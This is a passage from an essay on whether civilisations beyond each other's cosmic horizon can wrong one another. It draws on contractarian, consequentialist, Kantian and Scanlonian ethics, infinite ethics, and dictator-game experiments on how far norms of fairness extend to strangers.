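His argument therefore gives a different answer from the formula when two civilisations used to be in contact. Suppose B pays A to look after its archives, and the expansion of space then carries B out of reach. Under the formula, A may sell the archives as soon as B is out of reach. Gauthier's argument implies that A should keep them, because B would have paid only a civilisation it could recognise as trustworthy, so being trustworthy was to A's advantage.

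On the usual theory of self-interest, an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the person who does it. As Parfit (2001) explains, Gauthier applies this test to dispositions instead, and counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that passes. Parfit asks how an act can be rational in self-interested terms when the agent knows it will be worse for her. Once B has gone and A has its fee, selling the archives is plainly better for A, and it is hard to see why A should still act on a disposition just because it was useful earlier.

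Gauthier's argument doesn't help civilisations that have never had any dealings with each other. In Darwall's (2022) summary of the theory, people should keep mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and do what is best for themselves in any other situation. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, likewise describes this constraint on self-interest as worth having because of its benefits in interactions with people who are similarly disposed.

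Gauthier's Lockean proviso requires that people come to the bargain without having bettered themselves by making others worse off. This seems to forbid theft even before any agreement. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the proviso is needed because people won't reliably keep an agreement that began with coercion. That reason doesn't apply to civilisations that will never make an agreement.

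### People with nothing to offer

The main objection is that this view excludes too many people. Contractarians derive moral norms from agreements between self-interested parties, each of whom must be able to contribute something or at least cause trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement could exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Brian Barry (1989) thinks Hume's conditions explain very well when people will in fact behave justly. They explain why victors enslaved the people they defeated, and why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia. But Barry thinks they don't make any of this just. He distinguishes a bargain that suits both sides from conduct that an impartial judge could accept.

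Hume's own example raises a problem for his theory. He says that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine that they stood to the Indians as humans stand to animals, and so to abandon justice and even humanity. He seems to think they were mistaken, but on his theory they can only have been mistaken about how weak the Indians were. If the Indians had been as helpless as the Europeans imagined, taking their land might have been cruel but couldn't have been unjust.

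Future generations are the closest parallel to civilisations beyond a horizon. People in the year 3000 can't retaliate against those who drained their aquifer, so L is zero. Hubin says in *Justice and Future Generations* that obligations to people whose lives don't overlap with ours couldn't come from mutual benefit or from any agreement, explicit or implicit. He starts by assuming that we have no obligations to them, and that people who speak as if we did are speaking loosely. Brandstedt's *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (2015) examines the worry that justice between generations makes no sense if Hume's and Rawls's conditions don't hold between them.

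Most people would find that very hard to accept. If they are right that draining the aquifer is an injustice, justice can apply even when L is zero, so the lack of retaliation can't prove that justice stops at a horizon. The parallel ends there, because it is clear what later people lose, while someone who thinks that A can wrong a civilisation beyond its horizon still has to explain what A does to it.

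Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Allen Buchanan on a related problem. Whether someone can contribute depends partly on how their society organises cooperation. If a society ran everything by written instructions, fluent readers could contribute, but many other people would become dependants. If justice holds only among contributors, we can't use it to judge whether that arrangement was fair to the people it excluded. This matters less for civilisations that were always out of reach, because nobody arranged the cosmic horizon. But if a powerful civilisation disarmed a neighbour and then robbed it, the thefts would not be unjust on the mutual-advantage view, because the neighbour could no longer respond.

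### Contractarian replies

A contractarian can answer part of the objection about future generations by pointing out that generations overlap. People who drain an aquifer will grow old and need help from the young, who may resent what they did. The young will later depend on people younger still, so each generation has some reason to preserve what the next will need. This reasoning is weaker for damage that appears only after several centuries.

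In space, a civilisation halfway between A and B may be able to deal with both, but it can't tell B what A did if that news can't reach B directly. It would punish A only if it cared about the theft itself.

The replies about disability are harder to apply to A and B. One is that many disabled people already contribute, or could if others accommodated them, so including them benefits everybody. For those who can't, Lawrence Becker proposes a form of social insurance. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis add that people who depend on care contribute by trusting their carers, because widespread trust makes agreements easier to enforce. But no accommodation could enable B to contribute to A, and B's trust has no effect on A.

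Third parties offer a more promising route to moral standing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing of his own. If Jane accepts, she has duties to Rosko, although he has agreed to nothing. Andrew Cohen has argued for this kind of indirect standing, and his *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016) claims that contractarianism can require decent treatment for many animals.

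In the same way, A's neighbour C might refuse to deal with A unless A leaves distant civilisations alone. Suppose C would make A lose 4 a round if C knew that A had stolen from B, but C has only a 1 in 40 chance of finding out. A's expected loss is 0.1 a round, so A does better by refraining only if δ is at least 0.91. This protection also depends on what C cares about. Bob's agreement protects Rosko because Bob is fond of him, so an animal that nobody likes would have no such protection.

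Eggers replies more generally in *Applied ethics* that modern contractarians have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind. Being unable to consent therefore doesn't exclude anyone, and it shouldn't matter that B can't speak to A. But even in an imagined negotiation, a self-interested A would want to know what it stood to gain.

Rawls suggests another test, which Barry quotes: "those who can give justice are owed justice". Any civilisation that has held together for long probably has the capacity for justice, so the test would include most of those beyond the horizon. The test still ties being owed justice to being able to give it, but it doesn't require the parties to benefit each other. A contractarian who accepts the test therefore gives up the argument that taking from distant civilisations can't be unjust.

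### Constraint towards parties known only by inference

Gauthier's conditional cooperators need to recognise each other's dispositions, but it isn't obvious that this requires contact. He grants that their disposition may be a disadvantage if they can't tell fellow cooperators from egoists reasonably well. How well they need to do this depends on the payoffs and on how many cooperators there are.

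In the invented theft game, suppose that a share r of civilisations are conditional cooperators and the rest always steal. Two cooperators recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise steal from each other. A cooperator mistakes a thief for another cooperator with probability q, in which case it refrains while the thief robs it. On average, a cooperator then gets −3 + 3rp − (1 − r)q, and a thief gets −3 + 4rq. Being a cooperator is better when

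p/q > 1 + 1/(3r).

If half of all civilisations are cooperators, being one is an advantage only if cooperators are more than 1.67 times as likely to trust each other as to trust a thief. If only a tenth are cooperators, they must be more than 4.33 times as likely. If they are equally likely to trust both, being a cooperator is never an advantage, however common cooperators are.

As with the embargo on thieves, B can judge A only by its kind, so it would trust a dishonest civilisation as readily as an honest one with the same history. For civilisations of A's kind, p and q are then equal, so A does better as a thief and can rely on the good name of the others. Constraint could pay only if B's beliefs tracked what A is really like, perhaps because B could reconstruct A's reasoning in detail. Gauthier's theory would then reach across the horizon, but only between civilisations capable of this.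 (A might instead treat its own disposition as evidence about B's, but that is the argument from correlated decisions.)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier revised his theory in 2013 and stopped describing the parties as people who maximise their own payoffs and bargain over the result. Instead, rational cooperators aim for an outcome in which no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual theft fails that test, so two rational cooperators would refrain. The revised theory suits strangers somewhat better, since they no longer have to be persuaded that restraint serves each of them individually. But A still needs grounds for thinking that B is a rational cooperator too, because A gets −4 if it alone refrains.

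Neither version protects a civilisation that A can work out in detail but that has never thought about A. A could easily exploit such a civilisation, because its behaviour is a fixed fact for A, like whether Brian has to deliver pizza. A's choice is therefore parametric, and Gauthier does not object to egoism in parametric choices.

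## The argument that harm and wrong do not depend on contact

Most people think that robbing a person in a coma wrongs her, even though the robber faces no retaliation and breaks no bargain. Several moral theories explain this without appealing to what the victim could do in return or what other civilisations think of theft. Two of the candidate acts illustrate how these theories apply to civilisations beyond contact. The theories agree about running simulated copies of a distant people for one's own ends if the copies are miserable, but disagree if they are happy. Copying that people's discoveries is not clearly wrong under any of the theories.

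### Counting everyone's welfare

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, and impartial consequentialists give everyone's welfare equal weight. The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick (1907), in *Methods of Ethics*, called this "the point of view of the universe". Peter Singer applied the same idea to famine relief in 1972, saying it makes no moral difference whether the person he helps is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger in Bengal ten thousand miles away. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed that distance in itself makes no moral difference. He allowed that distance can matter indirectly, by making help less certain to arrive.

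Help certainly won't reach anyone past a cosmic horizon. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* sets out Singer's principle, which requires us to prevent something bad "if it is in our power" to do so without a comparable moral sacrifice. We have no power to prevent anything beyond the horizon. Sidgwick's view has a similar limit, because he counts the happiness of beings "whose feelings are affected by our conduct". Although people beyond the horizon matter as much as anyone else, nothing we do affects how they feel.

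Simulated people are different because they exist here. If a simulator gains 1 by making them work in misery, and each of them loses 4, the simulator acts wrongly whether or not an original people exists somewhere. On this view, however, using people is not wrong in itself. If the simulated people were happy, their happiness would improve the outcome, even if the simulator created them purely for profit.

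Copying a distant people's discoveries makes the copier better off and nobody worse off. A consequentialist who looks only at causal effects would therefore approve.

The case of the wild planets is harder. A mines them, and B would rather A left them alone. Sidgwick thought that only happiness is good in itself, so on his view B loses nothing. Other utilitarians think a person's life goes better when her preferences are satisfied, even if she never finds out. On their view, A can harm B without sending anything across the horizon.

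Parfit gave a well-known reason to doubt this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a stranger with a serious disease and hope she recovers. You never see her again, and years later she recovers. Your wish has come true, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone any better. If only wishes about one's own life count, B's loss of 4 may not be a harm.

### Kant's two tests

Immanuel Kant held that morality binds all rational beings, human or not. Under his formula of universal law, you may act on a maxim, the principle behind your act, only if you could will that everyone act on it. Suppose A's maxim is to exploit anyone who can never respond. Every civilisation could act on this maxim and still protect property at home. A maxim of making false promises is different, because nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones.

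A maxim can also fail if you couldn't want everyone to act on it. Kant's example is a man who resolves never to help others, although he will sometimes need help himself. Civilisation A is in a similar position. It is out of contact with nearly every other civilisation and may even be inside somebody's simulation, so it couldn't reasonably want every civilisation to exploit those who can't respond.

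Whether copying discoveries passes the universalisability test depends on how one describes A's maxim. If the maxim is to use whatever knowledge A can work out for itself, A can will that everyone do the same, so copying passes.

Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating people merely as means. Someone who creates people to work for him, and deletes them when the work is finished, treats them merely as means even if they enjoyed their lives. A Kantian can therefore object to the profitable simulation of happy people, whereas Sidgwick's view supports it. Copying a discovery doesn't use the discoverer in this way, just as a builder who relies on one of Euclid's theorems doesn't use Euclid.

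### What others could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism relies on agreement too, but not on mutual advantage. Roughly, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected. In a 1982 essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, he proposed that morality applies to a being if it makes sense to speak of justifying something to a being of that kind. The being doesn't have to be able to help or hurt anyone.

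People whom a simulator keeps in misery can reasonably reject a principle that allows it, because they lose far more than the simulator gains. People whose discoveries are copied have much less to complain about, since copying takes nothing from them. Everyone would also have reason to reject a principle against using any idea that somebody else had already discovered, because in a big enough universe it would forbid almost every idea.

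Scanlon's theory also gives B's people little basis for objecting to what happens to the wild planets. In his view, people can reject a principle for reasons to do with their own lives, but not on impersonal grounds, such as the value of leaving a planet wild. What happens to the planets doesn't affect how the lives of B's people go.

### Wrongs that do no harm

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that people can wrong each other without doing any harm. He imagines letting himself into your house and napping in your bed while you are out. He damages nothing and leaves no trace, and you never find out. Yet he wrongs you, because he uses what is yours for a purpose you haven't chosen.

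The law sometimes takes the same view. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man took a surveyor onto someone else's unfenced land and surveyed part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, so the trial judge told the jury there had been no trespass. The appeal court held instead that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that the amount of injury may affect only the damages.

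Joel Feinberg, who wrote a four-volume study of the limits of the criminal law, thought that few wrongs are completely harmless. Even a careful trespasser, for example, sets back the owner's interest in controlling who enters. Feinberg also held that someone's interests can be set back without her knowing it, as when a slander ruins her reputation among people she will never meet again. On his account, B's ignorance wouldn't show that A had done B no harm. To show that A had harmed B, one would still have to say which of B's interests A had set back.

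Copying a discovery by simulation doesn't set back any obvious interest of this kind. The surveyor in *Dougherty v. Stepp* walked on the land, and Ripstein's intruder lay in the bed. A simulator uses only its own computers, much like someone who works out the shape of a field from home. If the wrong lies in using what belongs to someone else, the simulator hasn't committed it.

Courts have been reluctant to find a wrong even when something reaches the owner's property. Artists and protesters sometimes project images onto buildings without permission. *Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that two courts refused to help the owners because light is intangible and the projections did no economic harm. It argues that property law should protect the owners. But even if it should, a simulation is a different case, because it doesn't touch the civilisation it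 resembles in the way that projected light touches a wall.

Privacy may be a better basis for a complaint, since an exact simulation of a distant people would reveal what they say to their children and what they are ashamed of. Someone who secretly reads a diary wrongs the diarist even if she never finds out. But the simulator has not observed these people and may not even know whether they exist. The simulator is closer to a novelist who invents a character and happens to describe a real stranger's life in every detail.

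This defence is weaker if the two sides share a past. Suppose a researcher uses Ann's medical records to work out what the other Ann is doing in a recently split branch of the world. The records come from the life the two Anns shared, and neither agreed to this use of them. The researcher has contact with only one Ann, but has as much reason to respect the other's privacy.

### What distant people can own

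A civilisation beyond the horizon may own its planets under its own laws, but it is less clear that we would have a duty to leave its property alone. John Locke argued that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them, so long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a discovery easily meets this condition, since the discoverers have as much of it as before.

Kant's account of property depends more on contact than his account of respect does. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that if the earth were an endless plane, people could scatter so widely that they would never have to form a community. Because the earth is a globe, they can't avoid each other for ever and need common laws to settle who owns what. Civilisations that can never make contact are like the people on the endless plane. A Kantian can therefore hold that distant people deserve respect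 but have no property claims we could violate.

But two civilisations that can never send each other a message may still be able to reach the same star. The horizon is now roughly 16 billion light years away. Suppose A and B are 20 billion light years apart, with an unclaimed star halfway between them. Each can send settlers to the star, but neither can get a message to the other's home. If A's settlers arrive first and take everything, B's settlers find nothing left, and B's people at home never hear about it.

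Locke's proviso seems to protect B's settlers, although they don't own the star before they arrive. A may take some of the star, but it must leave enough and as good for them. On this reading, A has claimed more than it could rightfully acquire but hasn't stolen anything from B, though the result may be just as bad for the settlers.

The proviso is hard to apply when nobody knows how many latecomers there will be. A could leave half of the star's planets if it expects one other civilisation, but if it expects a thousand, each share may be too small to live on. If nobody else comes, whatever A leaves goes to waste. Robert Nozick's looser reading in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) allows A to take everything if latecomers end up no worse off than if the star had stayed open to all. A could then use all the planets now and set aside something of equal value for anyone who arrives.

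### Infinitely many beings

Impartial consequentialism has a further problem if the universe is infinite. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom points out that an infinite universe may contain infinite amounts of both good and bad, in which case a finite act changes neither total. In the usual invented example, the theft leaves the two parties worse off by a combined 3, but subtracting 3 from an infinite total leaves it infinite. A consequentialist who looks only at totals would have no reason to object to the theft, or to tormenting a simulated population.

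One reply, the approach taken in Goodman and Lederman's *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), is to compare outcomes person by person instead of comparing totals. We subtract each person's welfare in the second outcome from her welfare in the first, then add up the differences. The first outcome is at least as good as the second if the differences add up to zero or more in every order, or if their sum grows without limit in every order. For a single theft, the differences are +1, −4 and infinitely many zeros, so the theft makes things worse by 3.

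Goodman and Lederman show that, where there are only finitely many levels of welfare, no rule that satisfies three plausible assumptions can rank more pairs of outcomes than this one. The first assumption is that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The second is that relabelling the people in the same way in both outcomes doesn't change their ranking. The last is that if one outcome is at least as good as another, it stays so when each is averaged, person by person and in the same proportions, with a third outcome.

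The rule leaves some pairs unranked, which matters if A's choice is evidence about infinitely many others. If every civilisation robs another once and is robbed once, each loses 3, so ending theft is clearly better. But suppose half the civilisations only steal and the other half only get robbed. Theft then produces infinitely many gains of 1 and infinitely many losses of 4. Counting one victim with each thief gives −3 each time, while counting one victim with every ten thieves gives +6. The sum depends on the order of counting, so the rule doesn't determine whether ending theft would be an improvement.

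Someone who counts only causal effects is unlikely to face this difficulty. According to *On infinite ethics*, current science suggests that the speed of light and entropy keep our causal influence finite, so affecting infinitely many people would require acausal influence or new science. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending consequentialism to an infinite universe let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed. They add that improbable cases in which our effects would be infinite remain unsolved. Their result preserves the consequentialist objection to tormenting simulated people, but it also confirms that the feelings of people beyond the horizon are not counted.

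Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, instead gives infinite totals different sizes. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. If each person in an endless row has a welfare of 1, their total is an infinite number he calls ω. After the theft, the total is ω − 3, which is smaller.

To apply this to space, Ord adds up the welfare in ever larger regions around a starting point, though he admits that physical space has no natural starting point. The choice hardly matters for one theft, because any growing region eventually includes both the thief and the victim. With infinitely many thefts, it could change the answer. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* raises the related problem that, under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can reach conflicting verdicts when they use expanding regions to rank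 the same outcomes.

Knutzen, in *Every History*, thinks a problem remains even if one of these methods works. In an infinite universe, he argues, every physically possible finite history probably happens somewhere, and nothing we do changes which ones happen or how often. He imagines that someone called Ayumi needs your help. If your duplicates help hers in two-thirds of cases, your decision doesn't change that proportion. It only determines which kind of history you are in, and it is hard to see why that should matter from the point of view of the universe. By the same reasoning, if A refrains from tormenting simulated people, some duplicate of A torments them anyway.

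A consequentialist can answer that we should compare outcomes by how each person fares, because one victim's suffering is just as bad even though her duplicate escaped it. But *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that anyone who rationally wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some more than others. That would let A favour its own people, though it doesn't determine how much. If A discounted B's losses heavily enough, even the usual theft would count as an improvement.

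Knutzen prefers to explain the duty to help Ayumi as a fitting response to her as a person. On such a view, we owe people respect no matter how many other people exist, and slavery and torture remain wrong even if they happen infinitely often elsewhere. Scanlon's test also avoids the infinite sum, because it compares one person's complaint with another's.

### Duties when others don't comply

Kant's formula of universal law differs from the argument from correlated decisions, though both involve considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Kant's test is whether A could will that everyone act on A's maxim, and it doesn't depend on A's choice being evidence about anyone else's. If A's maxim fails the test, A should give it up even if that leaves A worse off and makes B no more likely to refrain.

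Scanlon's principles are meant for everyone to follow, but their merits are not evidence that anyone beyond the horizon follows them. The consequentialist case against tormenting simulated people likewise depends only on what happens to those people. All three views therefore give A a reason to spare them even if every other civilisation does the opposite. A could be certain of that duty without knowing whether anyone beyond the horizon is simulating its own people, or how those simulated people are treated.

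## Whether norms learned among neighbours extend to those who can never respond

A civilisation may have a duty to people beyond its horizon and still ignore that duty. Most of its rules come from dealing with neighbours. The LessWrong reader who asked about stealing from disconnected civilisations hoped that such rules would generalise to parties nobody can affect. Natural selection gives little reason to expect this. Experiments on people give more reason, though mostly for people who act on habit or can't be sure who will find out.

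### Rules that differ only out of reach

Suppose a civilisation has prospered without robbing its neighbours. It might be following the rule "don't steal" or "don't steal from anyone who can respond". If every party it has met could respond, both rules have required the same conduct and brought the same rewards, so its success is no evidence about which one it follows. Its success is evidence against a still narrower rule that protects only fellow citizens, because that rule would have led to wars.

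| Rule | Fellow citizens | Neighbours who can respond | People beyond contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't steal from fellow citizens | Spared | Robbed | Robbed |
| Don't steal from anyone who can respond | Spared | Spared | Robbed |
| Don't steal | Spared | Spared | Spared |

Reprisals and lost trade eliminate a rule against theft and exploitation that protects only fellow citizens. They can't eliminate a rule that protects everyone except people who can't respond, because those people can neither retaliate nor refuse to trade. A rule that protects everyone therefore survives competition with this one only if the burden of maintaining the exception outweighs what it gains.

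Suppose a civilisation has n chances a century to steal from people it believes are out of reach, each worth g. Let c be the cost of keeping the exception for a century. Let ε be the chance that a victim can respond after all, or has a friend who can, and let R be the total loss if so. The exception is then worth

n(g − εR) − c

a century, and the general rule does better if this is negative.

In the invented theft, g is 1, and R is 27 if the theft starts a permanent feud that loses the thief 3 a round, with each round counting nine-tenths as much as the one before. If the civilisation has 20 chances a century and ε is 1 per cent, the thefts bring a net gain of 14.6 a century, so the exception is worthwhile for the thief unless the burden of keeping it is greater than that. If ε is 5 per cent, each theft loses the thief 0.35 on average, and the general rule does better even if keeping the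 exception is no burden. This calculation leaves out the victims' loss of 4.

Some acts of exploitation don't help a civilisation grow. One that torments simulated people for amusement, for example, gains no extra fuel or territory, so g is zero as far as growth is concerned. Any disadvantage of keeping the exception then favours the general rule, though a small disadvantage may have no noticeable effect.

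### What the exception costs to keep

A civilisation that reasons well can easily forbid theft in general but allow it against civilisations it can never contact. It can calculate where its cosmic horizon lies, and it could add a sentence to its legal code limiting the law of theft to the region inside that horizon. Human law has maintained harder distinctions. European states used to hang pirates while licensing privateers to seize their enemies' merchant ships, and theft in port remained a crime.

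Creatures who rely on feeling find it harder to make an exception for those who can never respond. Someone brought up to feel guilty about taking other people's things has to suppress the guilt each time she makes the exception, and may find it easier to leave everyone's things alone. Practice at suppressing it might also make her less careful with the property of neighbours, who can retaliate. A civilisation that leaves such decisions to a few officials might avoid both problems.

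Neighbours may also trade less with a civilisation that spares only those who can respond, because it is a danger to any neighbour who might one day lose that ability. But like neighbours who care about distant victims, they can only react to thefts they discover, and they may never discover thefts that take place on the civilisation's own computers.

### Why further scales favour the general rule

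The same reader thought norms were more likely to generalise if civilisations still have further scales of coordination to discover. When tribes form a state, or states a federation, a rule that protects a fixed list of people has to change, but "don't steal" doesn't. "Don't steal from anyone who can respond" doesn't have to change either, so the need to adapt to further scales doesn't count against it.

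An exception that allows theft from those who can never respond can count against a civilisation that is wrong about who can respond. Suppose a kingdom dams a river that runs into a desert nobody has ever crossed, and people on the far side lose their water. Two centuries later they cross the desert with an army. If one in ten such peoples eventually arrives and holds the theft against the kingdom, then ε, the chance of a response, is 0.1. Each theft then gains the kingdom 1 and loses it 2.7 on average, so kingdoms that give up the exception do better.

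A civilisation with several experiences like this might be sceptical when its cosmologists say a region is permanently out of reach. With these numbers, it should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 3.7 per cent chance that its victims will respond after all. But the kingdom merely lacked a way across the desert, while no known physical process could carry anything past the horizon. A civilisation confident in its physics could become cautious about deserts and still keep the exception for the horizon.

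### How far habit carries

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested whether people who learn rules where cheating loses them money still follow those rules where it doesn't. Their 96 subjects first played about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money in a Harvard laboratory. In one version, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Cheating a cooperative partner gained 1 unit but could lose 3 in every later round, so by the retaliation formula a cheater risked losing 21 units. In the other version, the chance of another round was 1 in 8, and a cheater risked about 0.4 units to gain 2. Cooperation was common in the first version and rare in the second.

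The subjects then played several one-off games with anonymous partners. One was the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Subjects from the cooperative version gave away 22.7 per cent of the money on average, while the others gave 9.5 per cent. The experimenters had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group finished the first stage with slightly less money than the others, so greater wealth doesn't explain their larger gifts.

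The dictators' recipients had also taken part in the first stage, so the dictators might have been judging them by the partners they had just met. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran a similar experiment online with 237 Americans, in which the recipients had played no part in the first stage. Dictators gave an average of 27.4 per cent after the cooperative version and 16.5 per cent after the other.

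This result gives some support to the hope that norms extend to civilisations we can never contact. The recipients could do nothing in return, yet a rule learned under the threat of retaliation still affected how much people gave them. But the subjects had learned the rule only minutes earlier. The experiment also had only two versions, so part of the gap between them may come from subjects in the second version learning to be less generous than usual.

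The habit also had less effect on careful thinkers. The subjects answered three arithmetic puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Among the 65 who got at least one wrong, the first stage clearly affected later generosity. Among the 31 who got them all right, it had no significant effect. That group is small, but the effect also shrank as scores rose across the whole sample. This doesn't mean that the careful thinkers were selfish.

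Later experiments replaced repeated play with punishment by a central authority. People who had played under this authority gave more in a later dictator game than those who had played without punishment, but they were not directly more willing to pay to punish selfishness in others. In a second experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand, with 122 subjects, people who had played the cooperative version were more willing to pay for such punishment. This difference matters for civilisations beyond contact because the victims can't complain, so only the thief's fellow citizens could enforce a rule against stealing from them.

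### Fairness to strangers across societies

Students at Harvard have usually grown up among shops, courts and strangers, so their habits may already extend to people they will never see again. Henrich and colleagues (2010) compared 15 populations that differ in this respect in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They ran the dictator game and two related games with 2,148 people, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in Missouri, for stakes worth a day's local pay. They measured a community's dependence on markets by the share of its calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished.

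Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent, and were generally higher where people bought more of their food. The share of food people bought accounted for about half of the variation between populations. Exceptions included the Au and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, who bought little food but made fairly high offers.

This pattern counts against the idea that people automatically extend the rules they learn among relatives and neighbours. If they did, villagers who deal almost entirely with people they know should treat strangers about as fairly as city dwellers do. Henrich argues instead that societies developed new norms for dealing with strangers, and that the societies whose norms worked best grew and spread. This supports the suggestion that people extend the rule a little further each time they coordinate on a larger scale. But markets reward fairness to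 strangers because any stranger may become a customer, which gives no reason to be fair to people who can never buy or sell anything.

The evidence is a correlation, and communities that were already fair to strangers may take to trade more readily. Some players may also have doubted that they were anonymous. Members of world religions also made higher offers, but this result disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between continents. *Social preferences across different populations*, which reports meta-analyses of such games, notes that the findings of Engel's 2011 review of 25 years of dictator experiments may appear to differ from those of the market studies.

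### When people can take as well as give

In most dictator games the worst a dictator can do is keep everything, so the results provide little evidence about theft. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, added the option of taking. His subjects, students at the University of Maryland, each received $5, and the dictators received another $5. When dictators could only give, 71 per cent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35 per cent gave something. When they could take up to $5, only 10 per cent gave anything, and the median dictator took $4.50.

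In a final version, all players first earned their money by spending half an hour on mailings for a charity. Dictators could again take up to $5 without risk of reprisal, but 66 per cent neither gave nor took, and only 28 per cent took anything.

If the students had been following a general rule of kindness to strangers who can't respond, the option of taking should not have changed how many gave. List suggests that they used the details of the game to work out what was expected of them. Their respect for earned money looks more like a norm against stealing. It also fits Critch's definition, since people who have worked for their pay expect to control it. A civilisation beyond the horizon has presumably worked for what it has, but nobody on Earth has seen it do so.

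Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, found that people gave significantly less when they could take. They repeated the analysis in Engel's review and confirmed most of it, but Engel had found that an option to take made no significant difference to giving.

Ownership also matters in the "taking game", another version in which the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. In a pooled analysis of 39 experiments, dictators left recipients about 35.5 per cent of the money in this game, compared with 27.5 per cent when the dictators started with it. The choice is the same in both games, but people are more generous when keeping the money would mean taking it from someone.

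None of these recipients was as cut off as a distant civilisation. List's recipients were in another room, and List could see what each dictator chose. When experimenters can't see each dictator's choice, giving falls by about half. So some of what looks like concern for people who can't respond is probably concern about how an observer might respond.

### Uncertainty about meeting again

People often tip waiters in foreign restaurants that they never expect to visit again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* uses this example to introduce an evolutionary puzzle, because the waiter isn't a relative, can't return the favour, and won't tell anyone the diner knows. Andrew Delton and colleagues proposed in 2011 that such generosity can evolve because people are uncertain whether they will meet again. They can lose far more by cheating someone who comes back than by showing a little kindness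 to a stranger they never see again.

In the invented feud, a thief gains 1 from each theft but loses 27 if the victim comes back. Suppose one stranger in ten returns, and that 40 per cent of those who return and 90 per cent of those who don't look as if they won't. A stranger who looks as if he won't return has a 4.7 per cent chance of doing so. Since that is more than 1 in 27, robbing him loses more on average than it gains. A creature in this position does best to ignore the signs and rob no one.

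This could explain why people are kind to strangers who seem unable to respond, but it gives no reason for kindness to someone who certainly can't. Stealing from such a person gains the thief 1 and risks nothing. A creature with these instincts might refrain anyway, because its ancestors never needed to distinguish a zero chance of a response from a one-in-twenty chance, but a civilisation that can measure the distance to a galaxy can tell the two apart.

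### Hostility to outsiders

People may also learn from life among neighbours to be hostile to outsiders. In a 2007 model by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, altruism towards one's own group evolves together with hostility to other groups. Altruists make good fighters because they take risks for each other, and hostility leads to wars that their groups can win.

In a hypothetical raid, each raider takes a risk that costs her 1 and adds 3 to the haul, which all 20 members of the group share. A selfish member stays at home because her share of the 3 she would add is only 0.15, so a group of selfish people never raids anyone. In a group of altruists, everyone goes, and each ends up 2 better off. Here, the habit of making sacrifices for neighbours makes it possible to rob outsiders.

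This is compatible with the evidence about markets. Trade rewards fairness to strangers and war rewards hostility, so what a society learns may depend on which has mattered more in its history. Nobody can fight a civilisation beyond the horizon, so war can't reward hostility to it. But a society that has fought many wars may have got used to thinking that outsiders don't count, which is enough for it to adopt the exception.

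### Civilisations that act on reflection

The human evidence concerns people who decide quickly, often out of habit, and who can seldom be sure that nobody will find out. A civilisation deciding how to treat people past its horizon may have centuries to think and be confident that physics prevents them from ever finding out. Habits of cooperation can weaken much sooner. When experimenters brought people into a laboratory twice to share windfalls with anonymous strangers, experience of such dealings reduced people's intuitive cooperation.

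Reflection can also preserve the rule. The prediction that careful thinkers will be selfish in one-off games assumes that they want only money. On reflection, a civilisation might decide that it doesn't want to be a thief, or it might accept one of the arguments that harm and wrong don't depend on contact. It would then keep the general rule even if making an exception for civilisations it can't contact had no downside. Its reason for following the rule would no longer depend on the neighbours it learned the rule from.

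A civilisation might also extend the rule only partly. If it gave half weight to its neighbours' losses and an eighth to losses beyond the horizon, only the neighbours' weight would be above the break-even weight of a quarter. It would leave its neighbours alone but steal from people beyond the horizon, even though it cared somewhat about those people too.

Any decision to keep the general rule also has to last. Suppose a kind of theft has no effect on growth, so selection favours neither rule. In each century, 1 per cent of the civilisations with the general rule add the exception, and 0.1 per cent of those with the exception drop it. If all of them start with the general rule, half will have the exception after about 7,200 years, and about 91 per cent will have it in the long run. If the rates were swapped, about 91 per cent would have the general rule in the long run. The general rule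 may be easier to teach because it has no exception, which would help it last. But adding the exception can benefit somebody immediately, and the people it harms can't object.

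## How the distribution of power affects whether such norms arise

The victims of such an exception can't object, but someone in the civilisation making it might. Whether that person can do anything depends on who holds power. The LessWrong reader who asked about disconnected civilisations thought a norm against robbing them was less likely to arise if one company had taken over the world.

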